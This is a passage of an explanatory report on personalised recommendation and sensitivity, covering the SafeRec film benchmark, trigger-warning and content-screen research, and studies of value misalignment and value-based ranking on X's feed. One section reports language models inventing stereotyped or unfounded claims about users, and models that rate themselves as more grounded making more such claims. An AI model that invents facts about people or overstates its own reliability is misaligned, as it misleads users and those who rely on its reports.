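The conversations in SafeRec are real requests from Reddit, but the sensitivities were added later. A language model read each conversation and chose one trait from the list, or none. The researchers then added a sentence such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please" to what the user had written. In one example, a user who has just watched *Manchester by the Sea*, a film about grief, asks for more strong, moving films. The language model chose "mental health portrayal sensitive", and the researchers added a request to avoid films that stigmatise mental illness, though nothing in the original suggests that the user had this sensitivity.

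Because the added sentence states the limit openly, the test mainly measures whether a recommender acts on a stated sensitivity. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that it measures much less well whether a recommender would detect one that the user only hints at over several messages.

The choice of limits also affects how bad the other systems look. For the first stage of training, the researchers gave the language model both the conversation and the recommended films, and told it to pick the trait those films were most likely to violate. Ordinary good answers will tend to break a limit chosen this way, so GPT-5.2's 35.1% is not an estimate of how often it would upset real viewers.

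GPT-5.2 also had no training for this test. Its prompt presumably included the added sentence, but it had no access to the tags or the threshold of 0.66, whereas the trained models had learned from thousands of answers corrected using the same database. A fairer comparison would use Tang and Winoto's old two-layer design, in which GPT-5.2 would list twenty films and a filter would look each one up and delete those above the threshold. This would remove every violation the database can detect and might well keep more of GPT-5.2's higher recall. Hao and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it's unclear how much the training adds beyond a simple filter.

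The rarest sensitivities are barely tested. One trait accounts for 44% of the film conversations, and the four most common account for 78%. The phobia of needles, which the project uses as an example of a sensitivity, appears in about two of the 21,425 conversations (0.01%), and phobias of spiders and reptiles together appear in about six more. The average violation rate therefore shows little about how the trained models would treat someone with one of these phobias. People can also have more than one sensitivity. Hao and colleagues imagine someone with a severe phobia of firearms who asks for a recommendation for an eight-year-old and also wants no gore or sudden frights, but their method would assign this person only one trait.

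In a smaller audit of fifty test cases, annotators thought that the chosen trait fitted the user in 93.3% of cases, and rated the added sentences 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. But they judged that the reference answers respected the user's limit in only 74% of cases, even though the researchers had kept only films that the database listed as safe. The figure may be this low partly because one unsuitable film out of several can make a case fail, but it still means that the annotators' judgments conflicted with the database's labels in about a quarter of cases. If the training conversations have the same problem, the second stage sometimes rewarded a model for recommending films that a person would have called a violation.

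No live users took part in this work. Nobody with a phobia watched a recommended film, so the results cannot show whether viewers were less distressed. Whether avoidance helps people with phobias in the long run is a separate question. Neither this work nor that of Kovacs and colleagues measured anyone's later preferences, and neither could have done so from its dataset, which recorded only choices people had already made.

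### Guessing a sensitivity wrongly

The admirer of *Manchester by the Sea* seems to have been given a sensitivity by mistake. When a sensitivity is rare, such mistakes can easily outnumber correct guesses. For example, if 20 of 1,000 viewers had a phobia of needles, and a system detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others, it would flag 18 people who have the phobia and 49 who don't. Voters on Does the Dog Die found needles in 1,961 of the films that Kovacs and colleagues collected, and the system would hide all of these from the 49 people as well.

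Language models often invent facts about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set them personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's flat. A separate model then sorted every claim about the user by whether the three facts supported it. Its judgments of whether a claim went beyond the facts matched a human annotator's 95% of the time. For each of the twelve models, between 35% and 49% of claims were stereotypes or had no basis.

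These figures probably overstate the danger for a film service. The rate reached 59% on imaginative tasks, such as describing a stranger's flat from three facts, which nobody can do without making things up. It was 27% on concrete tasks such as choosing a present, which is closer to recommending a film, but that would still be a lot of unfounded limits. The errors may also last. In a pilot with two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation, most of the models kept adding guesses to their notes at a steady rate, and the five that added fastest removed at most 5% of them. However, the models were told to preserve their existing notes, so the pilot can't show how a memory with better instructions would behave.

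Asking a model to check its own claims only partly helps. Sun and colleagues found that each model could rank its claims by how well supported they were with moderate accuracy, but models that reported fewer unfounded claims tended to make more of them. The second finding is uncertain because it comes from only twelve models, but it's a reason not to choose a recommender by how confident it appears.

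Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 of these inferences. Participants thought 77% were accurate, and they were more curious than upset. They rated about 10% as both wrong and uncomfortable. One participant found that the tool had treated a single request as a lasting habit, and wanted to be able to reply "I only asked you one time". A film service could easily make the same mistake with someone who once asked for a film without needles because a nervous sister was visiting.

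A further 7% of the inferences were accurate but unwelcome. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences, but some preferred to restrict who could use the accurate ones. Their comfort averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale if the platform itself used an inference and 2.58 if advertisers did. The law may treat an inference about trauma as health data. The percentages don't reflect how often these cases would normally occur, because each participant chose half of the inferences and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive.

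*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) describes one way around the problem, a method that relies on users' reports of unwanted content instead of inferring a trait. The operator sets a ceiling on the share of unwanted recommendations, and a statistical technique called conformal risk control uses past feedback to decide how strict the filter must be to stay below it. The method works with any recommender and doesn't require information about why someone dislikes a video. However, a lower ceiling leaves fewer or less useful recommendations, and the ceiling is guaranteed only on average. The method suits someone who is tired of wedding videos better than someone with a phobia, who would have to see several upsetting scenes before the filter learned to avoid them.

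A service can instead ask users about their sensitivities. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks about the user's background before it answers, because the same chatbot answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. It needs 2.7 questions on average. A film service could manage with one, such as whether to leave out films with needles. A wrong guess about the viewer would then waste a few seconds of their time instead of hiding 1,961 films from them.

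But a user who is asked the question can tell what the system has guessed. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues gave an average comfort rating of 3.17 to inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 to those they found both intrusive and surprising. A viewer who has never mentioned an assault may not want a film service to ask whether to leave out scenes of assault. Asking every new user the same questions avoids that surprise, because it implies nothing about any particular user. However, a list that covered all 137 of Does the Dog Die's warnings would be far too long for most people to finish.

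## Experiments on trigger warnings and sensitive-content screens

Suppose a viewer tells a film service that they are afraid of needles, and the service hides every film that shows one. The filter saves the viewer some unpleasant moments, but nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether a year of such filtering weakens the fear, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. The closest evidence comes from research on two milder measures. Trigger warnings are notices that upcoming material may bring back painful memories. Sensitive-content screens are the blurs that Instagram places over graphic images until the user taps to see them.

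### Whether warnings reduce distress

People who favour warnings expect them to help readers either avoid the material or prepare for it. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined twelve studies to test both claims in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. In Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, they report that the studies had more than 7,000 participants in total and that 142 of the 144 effects came from samples that included trauma survivors. Their synthesis still appears to be the most recent.

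In the table, d is the difference between people who got a warning and people who didn't, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The effect sizes come from the 2022 preprint, which Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* summarises. The numbers of studies come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Confidence interval |
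|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety between the warning and the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material, and the material then upset them as much as it upset people who weren't warned. The effect on anxiety was 0.43, which means that about two-thirds of warned people were more anxious than the average unwarned person. The result for distress is precise enough to rule out a meaningful reduction, at least over a single session. It is less clear whether warnings lead people to avoid material. *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (British Psychological Society, 2023) describes a study in which people who could choose between articles picked the ones with warnings more often.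 The meta-analysis excluded film age ratings, and most of its participants were adults in Western countries.

Warnings likely fail in part because they typically predict a bad reaction without explaining how to deal with it. *Beyond the blur*, a doctoral thesis (Simister, 2024), found that people felt less distress at negative images when they had instructions to distract themselves or think about the image differently. The wording may matter too. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a violent twelve-minute film and kept a diary for three days. Those who had read only that the film might be distressing had more unwanted memories of it than those who had read a detailed description. Anxiety was similar in all the groups, including one that got no warning.

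### Trauma survivors and the place of trauma in their lives

An average over mixed samples could hide a benefit for the people warnings are meant to protect, so Jones, Bellet and McNally (2020) recruited only trauma survivors for *Helping or Harming?*. The 451 participants read passages from world literature, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings before the distressing ones. All participants rated their emotions after each passage and filled in questionnaires at the end. The researchers found that the warnings did not help survivors in general or those who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma.

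The warnings did change one questionnaire score. Survivors who had seen them rated their trauma as more central to their life story. According to the preprint's discussion, reprinted in the blog post *Trigger Warnings* (2019), people who see a trauma as central tend to have worse PTSD symptoms. Centrality also predicts later symptoms, but symptoms do not predict later centrality, and therapy seems to work partly by reducing centrality. If warnings increase it, they may strengthen the sensitivity they are meant to accommodate.

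There are reasons to be careful with this finding. The effect was small, and the researchers measured it minutes after the warnings, so it may have faded within hours. The wording of the warnings may also have produced it. In the team's related experiments, according to the free-speech organisation FIRE, the warning mentioned an anxiety response "especially in those who have a history of trauma". A survivor who reads that several times in a session is repeatedly reminded of being a survivor. Jones and colleagues reply that even a bare content warning implies that survivors are vulnerable, since there would otherwise be no reason to give it. That seems right for a warning about sexual assault, but a "needles" tag implies little about anyone's past.

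The finding also needs replication. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists no attempt to repeat it, and the same team has had trouble repeating its earlier results. In 2018, Bellet, Jones and McNally reported that warnings made people without a trauma history see themselves and others as more vulnerable. *Trigger Warnings and Resilience in College Students* (Bellet, Jones and colleagues, 2020) repeated that experiment with students and found none of the original effects. Among the 451 survivors, the evidence on these effects was either ambiguous or against them.

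PsyPost's *Trigger warnings might prolong the aversive aspects of negative memories* (2022) describes another experiment that hints at a lasting effect. Participants recalled a bad event from their own lives twice, two weeks apart. The researchers told some of them beforehand that recalling it would be distressing. The first recall was no worse for this group, but by the second, the event's impact, which includes problems such as trouble sleeping, had faded less for them than for the others. However, this warning was about people's own memories, and warnings about film scenes may not work the same way.

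### Who looks behind the screen

Instagram's sensitive-content screens protect only people who leave the image covered, and most people uncover it. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022) found that 80–85% of participants said they would uncover a screened image, or did so when shown one. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) used a series of screens to test whether people would stop after uncovering something unpleasant. Many kept uncovering images, and vulnerable participants again behaved like the others.

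*A nervous wait* (2023), from the same research programme at Flinders University in Australia, gives more detail on 263 of these participants. They clicked through a mock Instagram feed for five minutes and saw about twenty screens on average, of which they uncovered 71%. About half uncovered every one, and only 5% uncovered none. Participants probably uncovered more than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers had told them to expect questions about the images. The team excluded 34 people who said they had uncovered images because they thought they were supposed to, but others may have felt the same pressure without mentioning it.

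In a diary study, 261 people aged 17 to 25 spent a week recording the warnings they saw on social media and what they did next. *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) states that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway. This figure is misleading because it combines people who always looked with people who looked only sometimes. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that about 11% avoided everything with a warning and more than a third always looked, which leaves roughly half who looked at some things and skipped others. Some of this group skipped cruelty to animals or depictions of death, which is how a person with a particular sensitivity would use a warning.

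The diary study also found that people with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the content. But fewer than half of the participants saw any warning that week, so this comparison includes at most 130 people, and it doesn't show whether someone with a specific phobia avoids that subject. A reader commenting beneath the Association for Psychological Science's *The Following News Release Contains Potentially Disturbing Content* wrote that survivors of sexual abuse began using trigger warnings on message boards so that others could decide whether to read a post that day. A warning can serve that purpose even if most people decide to read on.

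More than half of the diary keepers who looked gave curiosity as their main reason. Screens seem to increase this curiosity by withholding information. In Simister's experiments, people uncovered images least often when the screen briefly described what was behind it, and the descriptions did not make them more anxious. If someone scrolling a feed taps a blurred photograph of an injured dog out of curiosity, the recommender may also count the tap as engagement and show them more photographs like it.

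### From screens to filters

Results about warnings apply only partly to filters, such as recommenders trained on sensitivity profiles, because a warning lets users decide whether to look, while a filter removes the item before they see it. When a filter works, users have nothing to be curious about and no unpleasant wait before the item appears. Warned people who look at an image feel just as bad as people who weren't warned, but this finding cannot be extended to people who never see the image.

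The second experiment in *A nervous wait* comes closest to testing a filter. Its 203 participants watched a fixed sequence of sixty images in which the twenty negative ones stayed hidden. Half saw Instagram's blur and warning in place of the negative images, and half saw a plain grey box. Anxiety rose in the first group (d = 0.39) but not in the second (d = 0.02), even among the 47 people who guessed that the grey boxes hid something unpleasant. The increase therefore seems to have come from the blur and warning rather than from simply knowing that something was missing.

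In the third experiment, 220 people saw the negative images themselves, and half of them saw a screen before each one. Anxiety rose steeply in both groups. The data were about six times as likely if the screens had no effect on anxiety as if they had one. Together, the two experiments suggest that hiding such images behind a grey box would prevent most of this rise in anxiety. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and took place about two years apart. It also covers only a few minutes, while a real filter might run for years and would show another post in place of the hidden one.

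The finding about centrality could apply to filters too. A survivor who ticks "sexual assault" on a settings page is also reminded that this subject is different for them, but only once, whereas a warning appears with every item. A filter that inferred the sensitivity without telling the user would avoid that reminder, but it would bring back the risk of hiding films because of a wrong guess.

### Whether avoidance keeps a fear alive

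Clinicians have a more general objection to helping people avoid what upsets them. When someone with a phobia of needles looks away from a film, the immediate relief makes them more likely to look away next time. They also never learn that the fear would have subsided if they had kept watching. In treatment for phobias and PTSD, patients instead face what they fear until it frightens them less. The three researchers who conducted the meta-analysis write in an article for Heterodox Academy that avoiding triggers makes PTSD worse and that most trauma therapists "would cringe" at using warnings to avoid them. On this argument, a filter should be worse than a warning, because it makes avoidance complete and effortless.

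Seeing distressing content in a feed differs from exposure therapy. According to *A nervous wait*, exposure therapy requires prolonged contact with the feared thing and a therapist's guidance. The patient has also agreed to it and usually begins with something mild, such as a drawing of a syringe. A feed sets the timing and amount of exposure by predicted engagement and moves on after a few seconds. Often the user has not chosen to see the content. Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, reports that roughly a third of secondary school students in England had seen material about self-harm online in the previous month. Most had not looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds.

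The reply rebuts the claim that an unfiltered feed will cure a phobia, but it does less to show that a filter is harmless, because a filter could maintain a fear even if the feed would never have treated it. The effect probably depends on what else the person avoids. Someone who still has blood tests sees needles regularly whatever their film service hides, while someone who has already stopped going to the doctor loses one of their few remaining encounters with them. Distress can also be a useful signal. Bridgland told Dolan that people who often need to avoid online content may have an underlying problem that warrants therapy, and a very good filter might keep them from noticing it.

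The harm that a filter prevents may also be brief. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes an experiment in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Whatever kind of warning they had read, they were more distressed immediately afterwards than two or fourteen days later. In *Reading "triggering" traumatic material does not appear to increase distress or PTSD*, Sanchez (2022) reports later research in which such reading did not increase trauma symptoms. Avoiding an hour of distress is still a good reason to want a filter, but if that is all the filter prevents, even a slight tendency to prolong a phobia would count heavily against using it.

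This does not apply to every sensitivity. Some people avoid certain films because of their religion, not because of a fear they need to overcome. Similarly, a parent who keeps horror from a six-year-old is not prolonging a disorder.

### An experiment that would test a filter

Researchers could run a direct test by recruiting users of a film service who have asked for a filter, for instance because of a phobia of needles. All of them would fill in the same settings page, and the service would then randomly assign them to one of three groups for six months. One group would get a working filter, another would get warnings on the same films, and the third would get neither until the six months were over. Everyone would have to agree to the possible delay beforehand. A fake filter would separate the effect of removing films from the effect of believing that a filter is on, but telling people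 with a phobia that they are safe when they aren't would be hard to justify.

Participants would record their distress in weekly diaries, and the researchers would use viewing logs to count the scenes with needles each person saw. They should measure sensitivity separately at the start, at the end and again some months after the filters are turned off. Clinicians often test a phobia by seeing how close a person will come to the feared object, and that would work here. For trauma survivors, the researchers would use questionnaires about symptoms and how central the trauma is to the person's identity.

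The group without filters or warnings provides a baseline for how sensitivities change over time. Suppose that fear of needles stays the same in the filter group but falls by a fifth in the baseline group, because people get used to seeing the occasional syringe. The filter would then have preserved a fear that would otherwise have lessened. A service that looked only at its filter users would miss this, since their fear didn't change.

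Such effects are likely to be small. An experiment with three groups would need about 400 people in each, or 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of them. That is more than twice as many as Jones and colleagues recruited, and the participants would have to stay in the study for most of a year.

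## How X's feed compares with its users' stated values

Most social media feeds rank posts by users' behaviour, which Lerman expects to favour fast reactions over considered judgement. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users reported. The accounts they followed mostly posted in line with the users' values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

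### Separating the algorithm from the accounts people follow

A feed can clash with someone's values because of whom they follow or because of what the algorithm does with those accounts' posts. X's two tabs help to separate these causes. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, while the algorithm fills "For You" with some of those posts and others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited active users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and had them install a browser extension that copied both feeds. Participants also rated how important each of Schwartz's nineteen values was to them.

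A language model then scored the posts for the values they express. The researchers had trained it on human ratings and adjusted it to account for raters' frequent disagreements. For instance, a post in favor of longer sentences for burglars might score high for societal security and conformity to rules. A reader who cares about security may still hate that post, because the score describes the post's content and not the reader's reaction.

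The comparison works as follows:

1. For each user, the researchers measure how often each value appears in posts from followed accounts.
2. Using the same posts, they estimate whether expressing a value makes the algorithm more or less likely to promote a post to "For You". A positive coefficient means that the algorithm raises posts with that value.
3. They rank the nineteen values by importance to the user and compare this order with the order by frequency, and then with the order by coefficient. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

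The estimates for conformity to rules, tradition, nature and caring were 0.023, 0.017, −0.003 and −0.012. A user who ranks the four values in that order has a correlation of 1 with the algorithm, and a user who ranks them in the reverse order has a correlation of −1.

The second step leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which can be most of the feed. *Twitter thoughts for you* found in 2026 that followed accounts supplied 27% of the first 300 items in one "For You" feed. The study's method would cover about a quarter of a feed like that.

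### What the algorithm raised and lowered

Of Schwartz's four groups of values, the algorithm raised conservation by far the most (0.133), especially conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. It lowered self-transcendence (−0.054), including caring, dependability, concern for all people and the preservation of nature. Openness to change rose slightly (0.034) and self-enhancement fell (−0.036). These coefficients show the direction and relative strength of each effect and are not percentages. The nineteen separate estimates are not independent, because the researchers derived them from four underlying dimensions that capture 90% of the variation between posts.

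X's algorithm raised both conservation and openness to change, which are opposites in Schwartz's circle of values, so a feed can raise tradition without lowering novelty. It also lowered both self-enhancement and self-transcendence, the other opposed pair.

### Who gets a feed that fits

The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ. The algorithm's coefficients had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' values. Both correlations are modest. For two of a user's values picked at random, the accounts they follow express the more important one more often in about 60% of cases, while the algorithm favours the more important one in about 45%.

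The table gives the correlations with users' own values by party.

| What is compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm raised | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought the algorithm raised | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
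| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The mismatch for Democrats held up when the researchers repeated the study. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' own article in Fast Company Middle East, describes the amplified content as more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure it depends on is so small. Users in both parties also overestimated how well the algorithm suited their values.

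The party gap may arise even if the algorithm treats Democrats and Republicans the same. The coefficients appear to be averages across all users, in which case the correlations compare each person's values with the algorithm's general tendency, not with its treatment of that person's own feed. If Republicans care more about tradition and security, as one would expect, an algorithm that amplified those values equally for everyone would fit Republicans better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the algorithm favours certain values overall than that it personalises each feed in the wrong direction. The researchers collected these feeds in the last two months of a presidential campaign, which may have strengthened the overall effect.

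A negative correlation also doesn't show that people dislike their feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on Twitter, as X was then called, in which users slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one. But they were less likely to prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Some people may also want to see views that conflict with their own, as Epstein suggested in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), while admitting to having no data on it. A wish for such variety isn't one of the nineteen values, so the study would count a feed that satisfied it as misaligned.

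### How replies could turn a feed against its user

If people follow accounts that share their values, an algorithm that learns from their behaviour should learn those values too. Likes and reposts would mostly help it do so, because users gave both to posts that matched their values. Replies were the exception, since Democrats replied, on average, to posts that ran slightly against their values, and Republicans to posts that matched theirs only weakly. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) wrongly states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

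Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X weights them heavily. Epstein and colleagues cite code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. They propose that users reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm learns that such posts get replies and shows users more of them, which brings further replies.

An invented example shows why better predictions would not prevent this. A woman who cares about homeless people has a 20% chance of liking a shelter's appeal for blankets and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. She has a 1% chance of liking a post that mocks people who sleep rough, but a 4% chance of replying to tell its author off. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the appeal scores 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335 and the mockery scores 0.01 + 1.08 = 1.09. Even if all four predictions are exactly right,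 the feed puts the post she despises first. If replies counted the same as likes, the appeal would score 0.205 and the mockery 0.05. Accurate personalisation can therefore still work against what someone values, because the ranking depends on how the operator weights each action.

The researchers observed what was in the feeds and what participants engaged with, but did not observe the algorithm learning from anyone's replies. The extension recorded engagement during the 24 hours after it copied the feeds, so the recorded replies cannot have shaped those feeds. The researchers assume that people had been replying in much the same way before.

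The evidence about replies is also thin. The team had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were about 65, which is very few for estimating how replies relate to nineteen values in two parties. The weight of 27 is also uncertain, because it dates from the year before the researchers collected the feeds. Platforms change such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, and Twitter had already revised its published table once before that analysis appeared.

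Popularity could produce a similar tilt without any loop. Epstein and colleagues also found that the likes, reposts and replies posts received from everyone on X matched participants' values less closely than participants' own likes and reposts did. This overall engagement also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that favoured popular posts would therefore promote much the same values, even if it learned nothing from the woman's replies.

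The paper describes its findings as consistent with the proposed loop and calls for a causal test with more data. The Fast Company article makes a stronger claim, calling the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might come from a larger supply of right-wing posts or from differences in how partisans react, and declined to speculate further. X could settle much of this by lowering the weight on replies for randomly chosen users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their stated values.

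### X's reply and the evidence for it

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in a post on the platform that the algorithm had once favoured replies but that this was "no longer true". He said the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait, or posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" in July 2026, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%.

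Bier's admission is probably the best evidence that the loop exists, because it comes from someone who had access to X's internal data. It supports the step that Epstein and colleagues could only infer. But it doesn't show how much of the mismatch in values the loop explains, or why the mismatch was larger for Democrats.

There is much less evidence for the claimed reduction in ragebait. The statement quoted by 404 Media includes neither X's method for measuring ragebait nor figures from before and after. X did make a change in July, a month before the study appeared. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported that X was boosting users' replies in their friends' comment sections, and *Twitter thoughts for you* quotes Bier's announcement of "a small tweak" to make posts more visible to friends.

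The published code also gives a smaller boost than Bier described. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August, puts the weight at 0.5 for a predicted like and 5 for a predicted reply. If the user and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, or four times the normal weight. "15x" may therefore be a loose description of adding 15.

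With these weights, a friend's garden photo that has a 1% chance of a reply gets 0.20 from its reply term, up from 0.05. A stranger's infuriating clip with an 8% chance of a reply still gets 0.40. The boost helps the photo compete, but a predicted reply to a stranger still counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The boost also applies equally to friendly chats and quarrels. If a friend posts a political rant that the user has an 8% chance of arguing with, its reply term rises from 0.40 to 1.60. Whether the boost reduces ragebait overall therefore depends on how often users argue with friends rather than with strangers or public figures who don't follow them back.

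There is a little outside evidence that feeds changed. *Twitter thoughts for you* repeated its count after the July change and found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items, up from 27%. The count covered only one person's feed and didn't record whether any of the posts were angry.

X has kept adjusting the system since then. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted reply between mutual followers still counted for 20 points in late 2026, and that X had begun to label posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post no longer add to its score. This would remove the incentive at the centre of the loop, at least for posts that X's spam check recognises. Mick thinks the rule is already in force but couldn't confirm it, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code. Posts that ask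 everyone to comment "yes" are presumably easy to recognise, but posts that make people furious without asking them for anything may be harder.

Even a 90% cut in ragebait might leave much of the mismatch between the feed and its users' values. Epstein and colleagues measured which values posts express, not how angry they make people, and the feed can rank a calm post about obeying the law above a calm post about caring for a neighbour. Researchers would have to run the browser extension again on feeds from after July 2026 to find out whether the feed now fits its users better.

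## Feeds ranked by values that users choose

One remedy for the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values is to let users say what they value and rank posts accordingly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a ranking from Schwartz's nineteen values and tested it on people's own X feeds. Several of these researchers had also worked on the study that measured the mismatch.

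### From nineteen scores to one order

The system first has to estimate which values a post expresses. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o each post's text, images and links, together with definitions of all nineteen values and two posts they had scored by hand. The model returned a score for every value, from 1 if the post expressed it slightly to 6 if it did so strongly. A score of 0 meant that the post didn't express the value or went against it. The user sets a weight for each value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the system adds up the products:

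post's score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's score for that value)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and every other value to 0. A nurse writes about sitting up all night with a frightened patient, and mentions that her ward has won a prize. Her post gets 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, so its total is 5 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 4. A founder's post about selling a company at 24 gets 0 for caring and 6 for achievement, so its total is −3. If X had put the founder's post first because more people were likely to react to it, the new ranking puts the nurse's post first instead. Posts with equal totals keep the order X gave them.

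Like X's own formula, this one is a weighted sum, but the user sets the weights instead of the company, and they apply to what a post expresses rather than to what the user is likely to do. Someone who argues with every provocative post can therefore ask for fewer of them, and arguing won't make the formula rank such posts higher.

Adding up the values has some odd effects. A post that scores 2 on each of four favoured values gets 8 and ranks above a post that scores 6 on only one. A bigger problem is that a post scores 0 on a value both when it opposes the value and when it has nothing to do with it. If the woman who cares about homeless people set caring to 1, a shelter's appeal for blankets would rise to the top of her feed. But a post that mocks people who sleep rough would score 0, the same as a recipe for soup, and would stay above the recipe if X had put it there. To push the mockery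 down, she would have to find a value it expresses, perhaps dominance, and give that a negative weight.

To check the scoring, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single rater differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model did at least as well as a single rater on all values except stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The comparison slightly favours the model, because an average of all the raters is less noisy than an average that leaves one out. A model that matches the average reader also may not match a particular user, who may see disrespect for tradition where most people see a joke.

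### Whether people recognise the result

The first experiment had 141 participants, all American X users. They filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds. Each participant then compared two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts four times, with a different value each time. One feed was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Participants said which feed contained more of that value.

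Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, so if people either saw the difference or guessed, they saw it in about half of the trials. The rate was 90% for caring, 62% for self-direction of action, and no better than chance for interpersonal conformity. Some values are harder to explain than others, and X's feed may already contain so much novelty and independence that ranking by them changes little.

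In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders while watching their feed change. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all nineteen sliders. They then tried to pick out feeds of new posts ranked with their settings. Those who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6% of trials, and those who had moved more than one in 61.5%. Moving more than two sliders made little further difference. The evidence for the drop is modest, because the main analysis found no significant decline with each extra slider and the team compared one slider with several only in an exploratory analysis.

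Most people hold more than one value, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. It doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking got worse, because a feed can follow six weights exactly without anyone being able to tell from twenty posts. But users who can't tell have no easy way to notice when the feed goes wrong. Recognising a feed also doesn't mean liking it, since participants had to say which feed matched the values, not which one they would rather read.

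The 47 people who could move every slider chose settings that only partly matched their questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.39, which means the sliders and the questionnaire would rank two randomly picked values in the same order about 63% of the time. One likely reason is that a person can work hard for success without wanting to read about other people's promotions. Participants also chose their settings while looking at a particular set of posts, and might have chosen differently the next day. A platform that set the sliders from a questionnaire would therefore give many people a feed they wouldn't have chosen.

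The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low tau supports this only weakly, because a random shuffle would also give about 0, but it does show that the sliders have a large effect.

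Before re-ranking, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in these feeds. This is compatible with the earlier finding that X's algorithm raised conservation the most, because the algorithm can raise a value that still makes up a small part of the feed. Re-ranking strengthened self-transcendence the most, followed by openness to change.

### A library, a description and a panel

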